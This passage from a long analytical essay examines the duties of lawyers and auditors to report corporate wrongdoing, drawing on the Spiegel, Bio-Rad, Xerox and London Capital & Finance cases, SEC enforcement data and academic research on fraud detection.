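Kirkland stayed on after Nasdaq removed Spiegel's shares on 3 June, and prepared the notices that Spiegel filed with the SEC as each further quarterly report came due. In them, Spiegel said it couldn't issue accounts because it was renegotiating its loans. The Spiegel examiner concluded that the real reason was to hide KPMG's warning and other bad news, and that Kirkland knew it. He found no record of either law firm warning the company again after May about the consequences of not filing. The German directors had come to regard Kirkland and Sorensen as "black painters", or pessimists, and considered replacing Kirkland until the managers in Chicago pointed out what that would cost.

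Kirkland argued in its defence that such notices aren't meant for disclosure and that the underlying facts were already public. Jack Levin, a partner, told the Wall Street Journal that "there are no rules that say you must resign" when a client rejects your advice. Cramton and colleagues answer that this is true when the client is choosing between lawful courses of action, but that a lawyer can't keep helping a client carry out an unlawful one.

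Spiegel expected an SEC inquiry, so it filed its annual report on 4 February 2003, almost ten months late. Investors learned that it had lost $587 million in 2001, not the $398 million it had announced. The SEC charged Spiegel with fraud on 7 March, and the company filed for bankruptcy ten days later.

### Whether outside notice would have saved Spiegel's investors

Crimmins wrote that in this case reporting up the ladder "was not enough". He thought that if the noisy-withdrawal rule had existed, the SEC would have acted sooner and investors would have had the facts. Spiegel's behaviour supports his view. It decided to drop its appeal against the Nasdaq delisting if it couldn't file in time, because decisions on appeal went directly to the SEC. It ignored its lawyers, its managers and the stock exchange, but filed when an SEC inquiry was coming.

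But the SEC already had reasons to look. The company had failed to file its annual report and had been delisted for it, and in June 2002 the Chicago Tribune reported that the auditors would have to issue a going-concern opinion. The SEC still didn't sue until March 2003. A letter stating that Kirkland had resigned for "professional considerations" might not have made it act sooner. Kirkland would also have had to disown the late-filing notices, though, which would have shown the SEC that the company's stated excuse was false.

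There is also some evidence that better reporting up could have worked. Otto told the examiner that he would have ordered the filing at once if anyone had told him that withholding it was fraud. He had an incentive to say this by then, but Kirkland doesn't appear to have given him that advice directly. The examiner thought that White & Case, which Otto trusted, could well have changed the outcome by telling the directors that Kirkland was right. Reporting up failed at Spiegel partly because the people at the top had already decided, and partly because the warning came from lawyers they had stopped listening to. A duty to notify the SEC would have avoided both problems because it wouldn't have depended on Otto believing his lawyers.

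### Why permission may not be enough

James Cannataro, Spiegel's finance chief, told Crimmins that the American managers had wanted the SEC to step in and force the company to file, but felt they couldn't call the agency themselves. Cannataro thought about making a complaint but, as far as the examiner's report shows, never did. Calling the SEC would have meant personally choosing to act against the man who controlled the company. If the law had required the call, it would have been much easier to make and to explain.

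Cramton and colleagues argue that a lawyer who is required to report can tell the client "I have no choice" and blame the rule. The client also knows that changing firms won't help, because any replacement would be bound by the same rule. But if Reyes is only permitted to tell the SEC, the company can press him not to, and it can favor a competitor known never to do so. By 2004, 37 states allowed lawyers to disclose a client's planned criminal fraud, yet Cramton and colleagues report that lawyers with that discretion almost always stay silent, even when silence exposes them to lawsuits.

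Their evidence also shows that a duty achieves little on its own. They note that most or all states require a lawyer to disclose a fraud on a court and four required disclosure of a planned criminal fraud. Lawyers still reported "astonishingly" rarely, and the states hardly ever disciplined anyone for keeping quiet. A lawyer who says "I have no choice" isn't persuasive if both sides know that lawyers who stay silent go unpunished.

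The duty also has to be plain. Cramton and colleagues argue that the ethics rules in Illinois, where Kirkland was based, already obliged the firm to resign and correct the false notices, but they have to combine the rules on assisting fraud, withdrawal, truthfulness to outsiders and confidentiality to reach that conclusion. Levin, a senior partner at a major firm, believed that no rule required him even to resign. He would have been less likely to miss a duty stated in a single sentence of an SEC rule.

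### Defensive reports and avoided questions

The usual objection to mandatory reporting is that people will over-report to protect themselves. If the SEC can punish a lawyer for silence but not for a mistaken notice, a cautious lawyer will send one whenever in doubt, and the SEC will have trouble picking out the serious cases. This is a real danger where lawyers lose little by reporting. But under noisy withdrawal, an outside lawyer would have had to give up the client with each report, and an in-house lawyer could have kept the job but would probably have lost the goodwill of colleagues.

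Deliberate ignorance, which Moser and Keller predicted, is more worrying, especially as managers can help a lawyer stay ignorant by withholding documents. The professors foresaw this in their letter to the SEC, and would have treated a lawyer as knowing whatever a competent lawyer would have insisted on seeing before doing the job. That standard is sensible, but an enforcement lawyer would have to prove, perhaps years later, which documents Walsh should have asked for.

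KPMG's conduct at Spiegel shows that the problem is real. As the auditor, it was the only adviser already under a federal duty that could lead to a report to the SEC. It knew that the company hadn't filed and why, but the Spiegel examiner found that it didn't report to the board, resign or tell the SEC. KPMG said it had seen minutes recording a "consultation" with White & Case, and took this to mean that a major law firm had approved the decision not to file. It doesn't appear to have asked White & Case whether the firm had approved it, or to have asked Kirkland, which would have told it the opposite.

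KPMG may have been careless rather than wilfully blind. Even if it had asked, it might not have had to make a formal report, because Section 10A requires one only when an illegal act materially affects the accounts, and the illegal act here was withholding them. Either way, KPMG was the only professional with a compulsory route to the regulator, and it didn't use it. Mandatory reporting rules need to require professionals to ask questions as well as report what they learn.

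### A general counsel who reported

Lawyers also stay silent because they expect to lose their jobs. Sanford Wadler was the general counsel of Bio-Rad Laboratories, a California company that sells equipment to hospitals and universities. In *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories, Inc.* (2019), Judge Bennett set out the facts in the light most favourable to Wadler because a jury had believed him.

In 2011 an outside lawyer found evidence that Bio-Rad employees in Vietnam, Thailand and Russia had broken the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids bribing foreign officials and requires companies to keep accurate books. The lawyer saw warning signs in China but found no improper payments there. Wadler, Bio-Rad's general counsel, later collected about 160 sets of Chinese sales documents, and 30% of them fitted a scheme in which staff padded shipments with free products. He testified that when he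 told the chief executive, Norman Schwartz, about possible bribery, Schwartz replied that he wasn't going to do anything.

On 8 February 2013 Wadler sent the audit committee a memo reporting "serious and prolonged violations" in China. He bypassed Schwartz because he thought senior managers must already know. The committee had the law firm Davis Polk investigate, which is the kind of response Part 205 is meant to produce. Two days after Schwartz heard about the memo, he told the head of human resources that Wadler had been "acting a little bizarre lately". By March Schwartz had decided that Wadler must stay until the company had settled with the government over the other countries. On 4 June Davis Polk told the board that it had found no evidence of a violation in China, and three days later Schwartz fired Wadler. Bio-Rad eventually paid $55 million over Vietnam, Thailand and Russia, and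 nothing over China.

Bio-Rad argued that it had dismissed Wadler for poor performance and that he wrote the memo to protect his job. It also asked the court to exclude evidence he had gained as its lawyer, which would have left him with little to show a jury. The Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude* (2017) rejected the request.

In February 2017 the jury found for Wadler on all three of his claims. It awarded him $2.96 million for lost earnings and $5 million in punitive damages. The trial court then doubled the lost earnings under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which brought the total to $10.92 million plus interest. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, left part of this standing two years later:

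| Claim | What the Ninth Circuit did |
|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act | Ordered judgment for Bio-Rad and removed the extra $2.96 million, because the act doesn't protect someone who reports only inside the company |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Set the verdict aside because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the bribery statute counted as an SEC rule; left the trial court to decide on a new trial |
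| California public policy | Upheld the verdict and the damages |

Willkie (2019) calculated that Wadler kept about $8 million, nearly six years after the firing. The surviving claim was against the company alone, so Schwartz would owe nothing unless there was a retrial. The claim also rested on California law, which a lawyer dismissed in another state can't rely on.

Wadler won even though Davis Polk found no violation in China, because these laws protect a reasonable belief even if it is wrong. But the decision on Dodd-Frank follows a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, *Digital Realty v. Somers*, that the act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Part 205 requires a lawyer to report within the company and lets her stop there. If she does stop there and the company fires her, she has weaker protection than if she had also gone to the SEC. A duty to notify the SEC would give her the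 stronger protection, though only once she had sent the notice.

### Whistleblower awards

Dodd-Frank also lets the SEC pay informants between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their tips lead to sanctions of more than $1 million. This payment could matter more than a right to sue to someone whose career may be over.

Lawyers generally can't claim an award for information they learned in privileged conversations or while representing a client, unless Part 205, state ethics rules or some other law allowed them to disclose it. Walsh may qualify if she goes to the SEC to stop the false annual report and stays within what Part 205 permits, but not if she sends in client secrets that no rule let her reveal. Without this limit, a lawyer could profit from reporting what a company said when it asked for legal advice.

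An auditor generally can't claim an SEC whistleblower award for reporting a client's violations discovered during an audit that securities law requires. Section 10A already requires auditors to deal with illegal acts, and a large award might tempt an auditor to bypass the audit committee or let a small problem grow to earn a larger award. The SEC's rules make exceptions when an auditor reasonably believes that going to the SEC is necessary to prevent substantial injury to the company or investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. They also make an exception once 120 days have passed since the auditor reported the matter to the audit committee or certain senior officers. Even then, the submission must not conflict with Section 10A. The exclusion covers the client's wrongdoing, so an audit firm's employee can still seek an award for reporting that the firm itself broke the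 law.

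## How often the duties are used and enforced, and what the low numbers mean

KPMG did not send the SEC a mandatory Section 10A report in the Spiegel case, and hardly any other auditors send them either. According to GAO, the SEC had received six reports by 14 December 1999, nearly four years after Section 10A took effect, and 29 by 15 May 2003. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2025) gives an average of about five a year over 29 years.

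That average implies roughly 145 reports in all, with between five and six a year since May 2003. The rate was nearly seven a year in the three and a half years before that. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made auditors answer to the audit committee instead of management and put them under a new regulator, but it didn't visibly increase the number of reports. However, the number of issuers has fallen from about 18,200 when the SEC wrote Part 205 to 11,484 in its latest estimate, according to PRIA's *SEC Renews Lawyer Violation Reporting Mandate* (2025), a summary of an agency notice, so the rate per company may have hardly changed.

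The SEC receives so few reports that it let its paperwork approval for them lapse in June 2021. Federal law doesn't treat fewer than ten responses a year as a "collection of information" that needs approval. The agency later asked to reinstate the approval in case it receives ten or more reports within twelve months. It expects companies and auditors to spend a combined five hours a year on the paperwork.

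The SEC told GAO that it investigates every report. Of the companies named in the first 29 reports, eight had faced SEC action by May 2003, ten were still under investigation, and the SEC had closed the other 11 cases without formal action. Eight of the 19 finished cases therefore led to charges, over matters such as fraudulently valued assets and understated expenses. The other 11 weren't all false alarms, since some of the companies had gone out of business, had very few assets or were no longer publicly traded, and others fixed the problems after talking to the SEC. Auditors clearly weren't sending the agency large numbers of trivial reports to protect themselves.

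10A reports also weren't the SEC's main source of accounting cases. The enforcement division told GAO that it had handled about 600 cases in its last fiscal year, about 23% of which involved accounting or auditing. That is about 140 cases, or 20 for every 10A report it received. The auditor will have noticed nothing in some of these cases, but the SEC was plainly learning about most accounting problems in other ways.

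### Auditors punished for staying silent

The SEC first charged auditors with breaking Section 10A's reporting requirements on 31 October 2000. By May 2003 it had brought seven such actions and settled six. In five of the six, the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years from practising before the SEC, and in the other they paid penalties. The seventh, filed in January 2003, was almost certainly the Xerox case against KPMG.

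DiBianco and Lawrence describe that case and four others that the SEC settled between 2004 and 2006:

| Client and auditor | What the SEC said the auditor did wrong | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| MCA Financial: Grant Thornton and Doeren Mayhew (2004) | Knew that MCA had hidden large dealings with a related party, and didn't tell its board when MCA sold debt using those accounts | $1.5 million penalty for Grant Thornton; suspensions of one to five years for three partners |
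| Anicom: a PricewaterhouseCoopers partner (2004) | Didn't investigate a $9.5 million sale of goods that Anicom hadn't shipped, despite earlier allegations of fraudulent billing | Three-year suspension |
| Chancellor: Metcalf Davis (2005) | Didn't check a contract amendment that the previous auditor suspected was fake | One-year bar on public-company audits for the firm; five-year suspension for its partner |
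| Xerox: KPMG (2005) | Didn't take improper accounting to the board and audit committee until the SEC was already investigating | $22.5 million in penalties, fees and interest |
| AremisSoft: PKF (2006) | Didn't report signs of invented revenue, including customer confirmations in matching handwriting | $2 million penalty and repayment of fees; permanent bar for one partner |

According to DiBianco and Lawrence, none of the auditors in these cases made a formal report to the board. They either failed to investigate or failed to tell the directors what they knew. Section 10A's special penalty for withholding a report from the SEC therefore didn't apply.

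A company can replace an auditor who objects, as the Chancellor case shows. Chancellor, which leased transport equipment, wanted to include the results of a business it was buying in its 1998 accounts, although the purchase didn't close until January 1999. Its auditors told the board this was wrong. According to the SEC, the chief executive and finance chief then fabricated an amendment to the purchase agreement to support their position. The auditors still objected, and Chancellor dismissed them in February 1999. They warned their replacement, Metcalf Davis, that the amendment might not be genuine. Metcalf Davis could have asked the acquired company's shareholders whether they had approved the amendment, but didn't.

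The SEC alleged that Xerox used improper accounting to close a $3 billion gap between its actual results and those it reported from 1997 to 2000. Xerox's auditor was KPMG, whose staff at Xerox offices in the United States and abroad repeatedly warned the firm's senior partners. KPMG told Xerox's finance chief and the chair of its audit committee that some practices were wrong and should stop, but the SEC said it should have forced Xerox to change them or, failing that, qualified its audit opinion or resigned.

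Two more recent cases are harder to classify because they involved failures to look for problems rather than failures to report them. In 2018 the SEC settled charges against the audit firm Crowe over a staffing company that went bankrupt after the discovery of about $100 million in unpaid payroll taxes (SEC 2018). Crowe had identified pervasive fraud risks but had no procedures designed to detect the tax debt. It paid a $1.5 million penalty, according to Constantine Cannon (2018). Two years later the SEC found that Schulman Lobel, a small New Jersey firm, had violated Section 10A because two of its audits lacked adequate procedures for identifying related-party dealings.

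According to King & Spalding's *SEC Suspends and Federal Court Fines Nigerian Audit Firm and its CEO* (2025), the SEC alleged that a client of the Nigerian auditor Olayinka Oyebola had filed audit reports with his signature and his firm's letterhead forged on them. Oyebola allegedly found out but did not tell the client's audit committee, the PCAOB or the SEC. He was also accused of misleading another auditor about forged bank records. The SEC charged him and his firm with helping the client commit fraud. In August 2025 each agreed to pay $100,000, a small amount for the conduct alleged, without admitting the allegations. The SEC suspended both for at least six years.

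### A rule for lawyers without a single case

Enforcement against lawyers has been even rarer. In March 2022, when Part 205 had been in force for more than 18 years, Lee said that the SEC had "never brought a single case finding a violation of the up-the-ladder rule". She added that a rule nobody enforces "may fairly be said to be no rule at all". In *“Minimum Standards” for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC*, Halper, Hogan and Magid (2022) disagreed with her about the need for more rules but confirmed that there had been no such cases.

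No such case appears to have followed. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes two gatekeeper cases from the first half of the year, both involving auditors. The most prominent case against lawyers in the update involved a Los Angeles mergers lawyer accused of stealing secrets from his firm's clients for an insider-trading ring.

Lawyers may be following the rule despite the lack of cases. Lee had heard of lawyers who reported up the ladder, sometimes setting off internal investigations, but these reports stay inside the company, so nobody counts them. The SEC does try to count the qualified legal compliance committees formed under Part 205. In 2003 it expected 20% of issuers to form one. According to PRIA, it now estimates that about 346 issuers, or 3%, have done so or will.

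The SEC does charge lawyers, but usually for taking part in a fraud, whereas Part 205 is aimed at lawyers who only kept quiet about wrongdoing. Lee's examples include Evan Greebel, outside counsel to Martin Shkreli's drug company Retrophin, who allegedly drafted sham consulting agreements and didn't tell the board what they were for. Another lawyer hid who really owned a company's shares, and a third passed investors' money through his client account despite mounting evidence of fraud. After many companies turned out to have backdated executives' stock options, the SEC sued the former general counsels of Apple, McAfee, Monster Worldwide and Comverse, alleging in each case that in-house lawyers had altered or fabricated records.

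The SEC came closest to charging such a lawyer in September 2004, when it settled with John Isselmann, the general counsel of Electro Scientific Industries, an Oregon equipment maker. In 2002 the company's finance executives had secretly cancelled retirement benefits for employees in Asia, which turned a quarterly loss into a profit. Isselmann then received legal advice that Japanese law didn't allow this. He tried to raise it at a meeting about the quarterly report, but the finance chief cut him off, and he didn't take the advice to the audit committee, the board or the auditors. Months later, he learned more and went to the audit committee, which investigated.

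Isselmann paid $50,000. The SEC treated him as a cause of the company's false report and didn't use Part 205, which wasn't in force at the time. But his conduct was close to a textbook breach of Part 205, because he had evidence, a senior officer dismissed it, and he didn't report it any higher. The case shows that the SEC can prove this kind of failure if the company's records become available.

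In January 2005 the SEC settled a milder case with Google and its general counsel, David Drummond. Google had granted employees more than $80 million in stock options without registering them. Drummond believed an exemption applied and didn't tell the board about the risk that it might not. As before, the SEC charged the lawyer with causing the company's violation. Drummond accepted an order not to break the law again and paid no penalty.

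Halper and colleagues give reasons for the SEC's restraint towards lawyers. Judgments about what matters to investors depend on the facts, and regulators can't easily tell bad advice from vigorous advocacy. The main reason is that the SEC usually can't see the advice unless the client waives privilege. Lee's speech supports this last point, though she draws the opposite conclusion. She said that executives accused of misleading investors sometimes imply they acted in good faith by pointing out that lawyers were in the room, without revealing what the lawyers said. The lawyers' presence then shields the executives from liability, and the lawyers are protected too because their advice stays privileged.

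Privilege is a better explanation for a small number of cases than for none. Companies sometimes waive it during SEC investigations, as Halper and colleagues acknowledge, and a company with new managers may be glad to blame its old lawyers. Over more than 20 years, some of the files that reached the SEC must have shown a lawyer who saw strong evidence and did nothing. A better explanation is probably the SEC's long-standing reluctance to judge lawyers' conduct unless they have broken some other securities law. Part 205's double negative also makes a case hard to win.

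### Enforcement since 2025

The SEC is now bringing fewer cases of most kinds. It reported 456 enforcement actions for the year to September 2025, the lowest total in about 20 years, according to Gibson Dunn. About 10% of these actions concerned companies' reporting, accounting or audits (King & Spalding, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026).

New SEC cases against auditors nearly stopped in calendar 2025. Forman and Karageorge (2026), in *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors*, counted two, compared with seven in 2024 and an average of almost 13 a year from 2022 to 2024. In both, the SEC alleged breaches of the rules on auditors' independence from their clients. The SEC's monetary sanctions against auditors fell from $16.5 million to $230,000. The PCAOB brought 37 actions in 2025, 31 of them before its chair resigned in July at the SEC chairman's request.

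Under Paul Atkins, who became chairman in April 2025, the SEC has put fraud first and given less weight to faulty records and weak controls. Sam Waldon, then its acting enforcement director, said in March 2026 that the agency wasn't looking for cases in which someone made an honest mistake, fixed it and helped the investors who were harmed. In 2026 the SEC also settled with a national accounting firm over a poor audit of a mutual fund, and imposed no penalty because the firm had promptly improved its procedures. This policy fits Section 10A, which also rewards companies for fixing problems, but professionals whose only offence was failing to report face little threat of enforcement under it.

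The SEC is also building a new team to pursue auditors. King & Spalding's *The SEC’s New SOX Group* (2026) predicts more investigations, though mainly of the worst conduct and not necessarily at the largest firms. It counts 50 separate SEC actions against auditors since the start of 2021. David Woodcock, who became enforcement director in May 2026, began his career as an auditor and has made financial reporting a priority, so such actions may become more common.

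*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) could make Section 10A's own penalty harder to use. The SEC imposes that penalty in its in-house proceedings, without a jury, and the Supreme Court held in *Jarkesy* that the agency can't seek civil penalties for securities fraud that way. Failing to forward a report isn't fraud, so the decision may not apply, but an auditor facing the penalty would argue that it does. The SEC can still suspend auditors in-house, and it can impose penalties there if the auditor agrees to settle.

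### Why so few reports

In 2000 and 2003, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) told GAO that companies usually act once an auditor tells them about an illegal act, so the conditions for a 10A report are seldom met. On this view, five reports a year is a sign that the duty works, because the threat of a report gets companies to act.

The theory is sound, because an auditor can delay the accounts until it is satisfied. The SEC, too, attributes the small number of reports to Section 10A's high threshold. But the profession had an interest in this explanation and little evidence for it. As of 2003, the AICPA hadn't specifically studied 10A reporting.

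John Dingell, the Democratic congressman who asked for GAO's counts, thought the numbers were abysmal. Auditors had made only 29 reports over a period that included Enron, WorldCom and hundreds of restatements, and he believed they were failing to do what Congress required. SEC officials had partly supported this view in 2000. They told GAO that the numbers might be low not only because management had corrected problems, but also because auditors had decided that reports weren't required. The AICPA rejected every reason the SEC gave except corrections by management.

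The SEC had also looked for missing reports, and by the end of 1999 it had found seven cases in which an auditor hadn't reported but perhaps should have. It concluded that four involved no apparent illegal act that required a report, and it was still actively investigating the other three. Even if all three auditors were at fault, auditors would have sent six of the nine reports they owed, which is better than Dingell's criticism suggests. But the SEC could only flag companies it already had some reason to examine, and investigations of frauds from those years were still going on.

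Others explain the low numbers by the professionals' incentives. An auditor or lawyer who reports a client will probably lose that client, while one who stays silent loses something only if the misconduct is discovered and someone takes action. Lee cites a New York City Bar task force which found that a partner's pay, or even a small firm's survival, may depend on work from one client's chief executive. She also quotes John Bogle, the founder of the fund company Vanguard, who said that money managers fear offending only two kinds of client, "actual and potential", and that the same is true of auditors.

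KPMG charged Xerox $9.8 million in audit fees over four years, or about $2.45 million a year. Suppose that reporting Xerox would certainly have cost KPMG the next ten years of fees, or $24.5 million. Suppose also that if KPMG stayed silent and was caught, it would lose the same fees and pay the SEC $22.5 million, for a total of $47 million. By this rough calculation, silence has the lower expected cost as long as the chance of getting caught is below about 52%.

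KPMG also later paid $80 million to settle a lawsuit by Xerox's shareholders, and adding that sum lowers the break-even chance to about 19%. This calculation leaves out KPMG's reputation, which mattered a great deal after Arthur Andersen's collapse, and assumes the firm decided purely by weighing expected gains and losses. Still, it suggests that private lawsuits, which Congress curbed in 1995, can do more than the SEC to make silence expensive.

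### Who exposes fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, identifies who first revealed each of 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of the detections, the media and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for about 10%, and the SEC for 7%. Auditors detected fewer of the frauds than the media did, although Section 10A was in force throughout and auditors had far better access to the books than any journalist.

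The profession's explanation could still be right, because the economists started from shareholder lawsuits. Their sample would probably have missed a fraud that an auditor noticed and the company quickly corrected. The study didn't measure how often that happened, but it found that when a fraud became large and public, someone other than the auditor had usually exposed it.

Their comparison of industries is better evidence about incentives. In healthcare, where many frauds cheat the government, an employee who reports one can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Employees revealed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of those in other industries. Healthcare companies differ from others in many ways, and an employee isn't an auditor. Still, the gap is large and is what one would expect if people who know about fraud speak up more when they can make money by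 doing so. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said that, as a result of speaking up, they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly.

Research on in-house lawyers has found a similar pattern. In *Executive Lawyers* (2016), Adair Morse, Wei Wang and Serena Wu compared companies before and after they gave a lawyer a seat among their top executives, using other companies as a control. The appointment was associated with a 50% fall in compliance breaches and a 32% fall in monitoring failures. The falls were smaller when the lawyer's pay rewarded business strategy. Companies that promote a lawyer may also be improving compliance in other ways, so the lawyer may not be responsible for the whole change.

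*Corporate General Counsel and Financial Reporting Quality* (2015), by Justin Hopkins, Edward Maydew and Mohan Venkatachalam, is less flattering. It found that companies with highly paid general counsels tended to have more aggressive accounting, though these lawyers seemed to keep their companies from breaking the accounting rules. One would expect roughly this from a well-paid adviser who wants to please management and stay out of trouble.

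A lawyer's formal power also seems to matter. Alan Jagolinzer, David Larcker and Daniel Taylor (2011) found that executives made substantially smaller profits from trading their own companies' shares where the general counsel had to approve each trade in advance. None of these three studies measured reports to the board. But they make it hard to believe that corporate lawyers simply do whatever executives want, and they suggest that lawyers exercise much of their influence long before anyone would need to report a problem to the board.

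### What five reports a year would imply

Whether five reports is too few depends on how many frauds auditors come across. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that 10% of large listed companies are committing securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. The estimate is based on former clients of Arthur Andersen, which had to find new auditors after it collapsed in 2002. Investors and the press examined these clients closely. If that scrutiny exposed every fraud at these companies, comparing them with other companies shows that about a third of fraud normally comes to light. The scrutiny surely missed some frauds, so the true share is probably lower.

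The expected number of 10A reports is the product of five quantities:

reports = issuers × share with a material accounting fraud × share that auditors notice × share left unremedied × share of those that auditors report

Suppose first that auditors always obey the law, so the last share is 100%. Some securities frauds don't affect the accounts, so assume only half of those the economists estimated would count. The share that auditors notice in a year is a guess. Only a third of frauds came to light, and auditors publicly revealed about 10% of those, so 3% is a reasonable floor. Auditors surely also notice some frauds that the company then fixes quietly, so the table also uses 10% and 30%. It uses both the SEC's 11,484 issuers and a narrower figure of 4,000, roughly the number of American companies listed on a stock exchange.

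| Issuers | With a material accounting fraud | Noticed by the auditor | Cases noticed per year | Remedy rate that leaves five reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3.5% | 3% | 4 | None: too few cases |
| 4,000 | 5% | 10% | 20 | 75% |
| 11,484 | 5% | 10% | 57 | 91% |
| 11,484 | 7% | 30% | 241 | 98% |

On the most cautious assumptions, auditors would notice only four frauds a year. Even if they reported all four, there would be fewer reports than were actually made. On the third row's assumptions, companies would have to fix 91% of the frauds their auditors noticed. That is high but not absurd, since an auditor can refuse to sign the accounts until the company corrects them. On the most generous assumptions, companies would have to fix 98%, which is hard to believe of managers who have committed fraud and directors who may depend on them.

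The estimates are rough. The 10% figure comes from large companies, and many of the SEC's 11,484 issuers are small. Section 10A also covers material illegal acts other than fraud, so auditors should come across more cases than the table shows, and the remedy rates would have to be higher.

Five reports a year could also come from auditors who don't always obey the duty. If auditors notice 57 frauds a year and companies fix half of them, about 29 remain, so five reports would mean that auditors report 17% of the cases they should and don't report the other 24. If companies fix 80%, auditors report 44% of the remaining cases, and if companies fix 91%, auditors report all of them. The count therefore can't show whether the AICPA or Dingell was right.

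The enforcement cases help a little in deciding between the two explanations. They show that some auditors did stay silent, mostly by never reaching a firm conclusion. Such auditors wouldn't appear in any list of withheld reports. Quiet remedies probably explain most of the gap between frauds noticed and frauds reported, because delaying the accounts is such a strong threat. But accepting the AICPA's view that they explain nearly all of it requires trusting auditors more than the cases of 2000 to 2006 justify.

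Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. Each large audit firm could count how many possible illegal acts its teams looked into in a year, how many they took to an audit committee, how many the company fixed and how many ended in a resignation. PCAOB inspectors already read audit files, so they could check the figures and see whether companies really fix nine frauds in ten.

Researchers could also take every company that the SEC later found had falsified its accounts and read the auditor's files to see what the auditor knew at the time. If auditors usually knew nothing, the problem is detection, and a stricter duty to report wouldn't help. If they often knew and the company did nothing about it, they are under-reporting. If they stayed silent more often when the client provided a large share of the local office's fees, or less often after a big penalty or lawsuit against another audit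 firm, that would support the explanation based on incentives. The SEC could help by publishing the number of 10A reports it receives each year, without naming the companies.

Lawyers' reports are harder to study because Part 205 doesn't require anyone to write them down. Researchers could anonymously survey general counsels about how many reports they received, how many went on to the directors and what the company did about them. Law firms' insurers may know even more, since they hear from lawyers who are worried about a client before anything becomes public.

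## What happens where auditors must report on suspicion

American auditors may send the SEC so few reports because companies fix their problems, because auditors keep quiet, or because hardly any case meets Section 10A's conditions. Britain, South Africa and Australia offer a rough test of the third explanation, because auditors in all three may have to tell a regulator about a reasonable suspicion even if the company is about to fix the problem.

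### Britain: PwC and London Capital & Finance

The British duty applies to auditors of financial firms regulated by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Regulations made in 2001 require auditors to tell the FCA if they reasonably believe that a firm may have broken a regulatory requirement, and that the breach may be of "material significance" to the FCA in deciding whether to use its powers. Auditors must also report serious doubts about whether the firm is fit to hold its licence or can stay in business. Reporting in good faith doesn't breach their duty of confidentiality.

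The auditor must report as soon as practicable. If the auditor doubts the integrity of the people running the firm, auditing standards forbid warning them first. Under Section 10A, by contrast, the board always hears before the SEC does.

London Capital & Finance (LCF) sold the general public "minibonds", which holders couldn't resell, and supposedly lent the money to other companies. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) to PwC describes the firm's audit of LCF's accounts for the year to April 2016. PwC expected a simple, low-risk job that would take two weeks, but it took six.

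On 8 September 2016, the day PwC's appointment took effect, the audit team was asking whether there was "something wrong". LCF hadn't produced its bank statements, signed loan agreements or proof of what its borrowers' property was worth. Payments from two borrowers had come from the same bank account. One team member told a senior colleague that the situation had become "exponentially worse" and that PwC might have to resign.

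Over the next few days the team consulted PwC's risk managers and lawyers. It asked for advice on the wording of an email to LCF, because it feared tipping off a client that might be committing fraud. At a meeting on 14 September LCF denied knowing about certain directorships, then admitted that it did when the auditors showed what they had found in public sources. A senior person with complete control of LCF's daily business was aggressive towards the auditors. There were also doubts about whether the borrowers existed. On 20 September the team reported its suspicions to PwC's money-laundering unit.

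PwC did not report to the FCA during the audit. The audit team received more documents and changed or abandoned several tests for lack of evidence, and a PwC auditor from outside the team reviewed the file. PwC signed a clean opinion on 10 October and resigned a year later.

LCF had issued £9.95 million of minibonds by April 2016, and it issued another £53.4 million in the next 12 months. When it became insolvent in January 2019, the total was £237.2 million, sold to 11,625 people. Nearly three-quarters of the bonds were therefore issued after April 2017, more than seven months after PwC first suspected fraud. An industry compensation scheme and the government have since paid bondholders £172.6 million.

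In August 2024 the FCA fined an audit firm for the first time, ordering PwC to pay £15 million for failing to alert the regulator (*PwC fined £15 million for failing to alert the FCA*, 2024). The FCA found that PwC had been negligent but not reckless or dishonest, and had not profited from the failure.

PwC was satisfied that a clean opinion was appropriate by the time it signed the accounts. The FCA didn't decide whether PwC had also stopped suspecting fraud, because the answer would have made no difference. The duty to report begins when the auditor forms a reasonable belief that something may be wrong, and a later change of mind doesn't cancel it. The auditor doesn't have to investigate to the point of certainty before reporting, but it can't wait a long time to see whether the suspicion goes away.

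The rule is harsh on an auditor whose doubts turn out to be unfounded, but LCF shows why it makes sense. PwC relied for evidence on a client that had already misled it. A regulator can compare the auditor's suspicion with complaints from the public and demand documents from other firms. If auditors reported only the doubts they couldn't resolve, a client good at producing paperwork would go unreported.

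Auditors are supposed to be open to the possibility of fraud in every audit. The FCA accepts that this falls short of a reportable belief, but the two are difficult to tell apart. It inferred PwC's belief largely from what the firm's staff had written and done, including the emails, the worry about tipping off and the internal report. A firm that wanted to avoid a similar finding could tell its staff to write less down.

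PwC's staff reported their suspicion only within the firm. A company's auditors must also report suspected money laundering, and PwC had written guidance on how to do so. Mishcon de Reya's *FCA turns its attention to auditors* (2024), a law firm's comment on the case, points out that the FCA doesn't disclose whether PwC passed the suspicion on to the National Crime Agency, which receives such reports. A report to the agency wouldn't have satisfied PwC's separate duty to the FCA.

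An earlier warning from the auditor might not have saved the bondholders, because the FCA would still have had to act on it. An inquiry by the retired judge Elizabeth Gloster found in 2020 that the FCA had mishandled warnings about LCF from members of the public, though a report from the auditor would have been harder to overlook. The FCA doesn't hold PwC directly responsible for the bondholders' losses.

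PwC's fine for not telling the FCA was about three times what it paid for the faults in its audit, though nearly eight years passed before it had to pay the larger fine. The Financial Reporting Council, the accounting regulator, had already sanctioned PwC and the partner in charge over the audit. It fined PwC £7 million, reduced to £4.9 million for settling (*Sanctions against three audit firms*, 2024).

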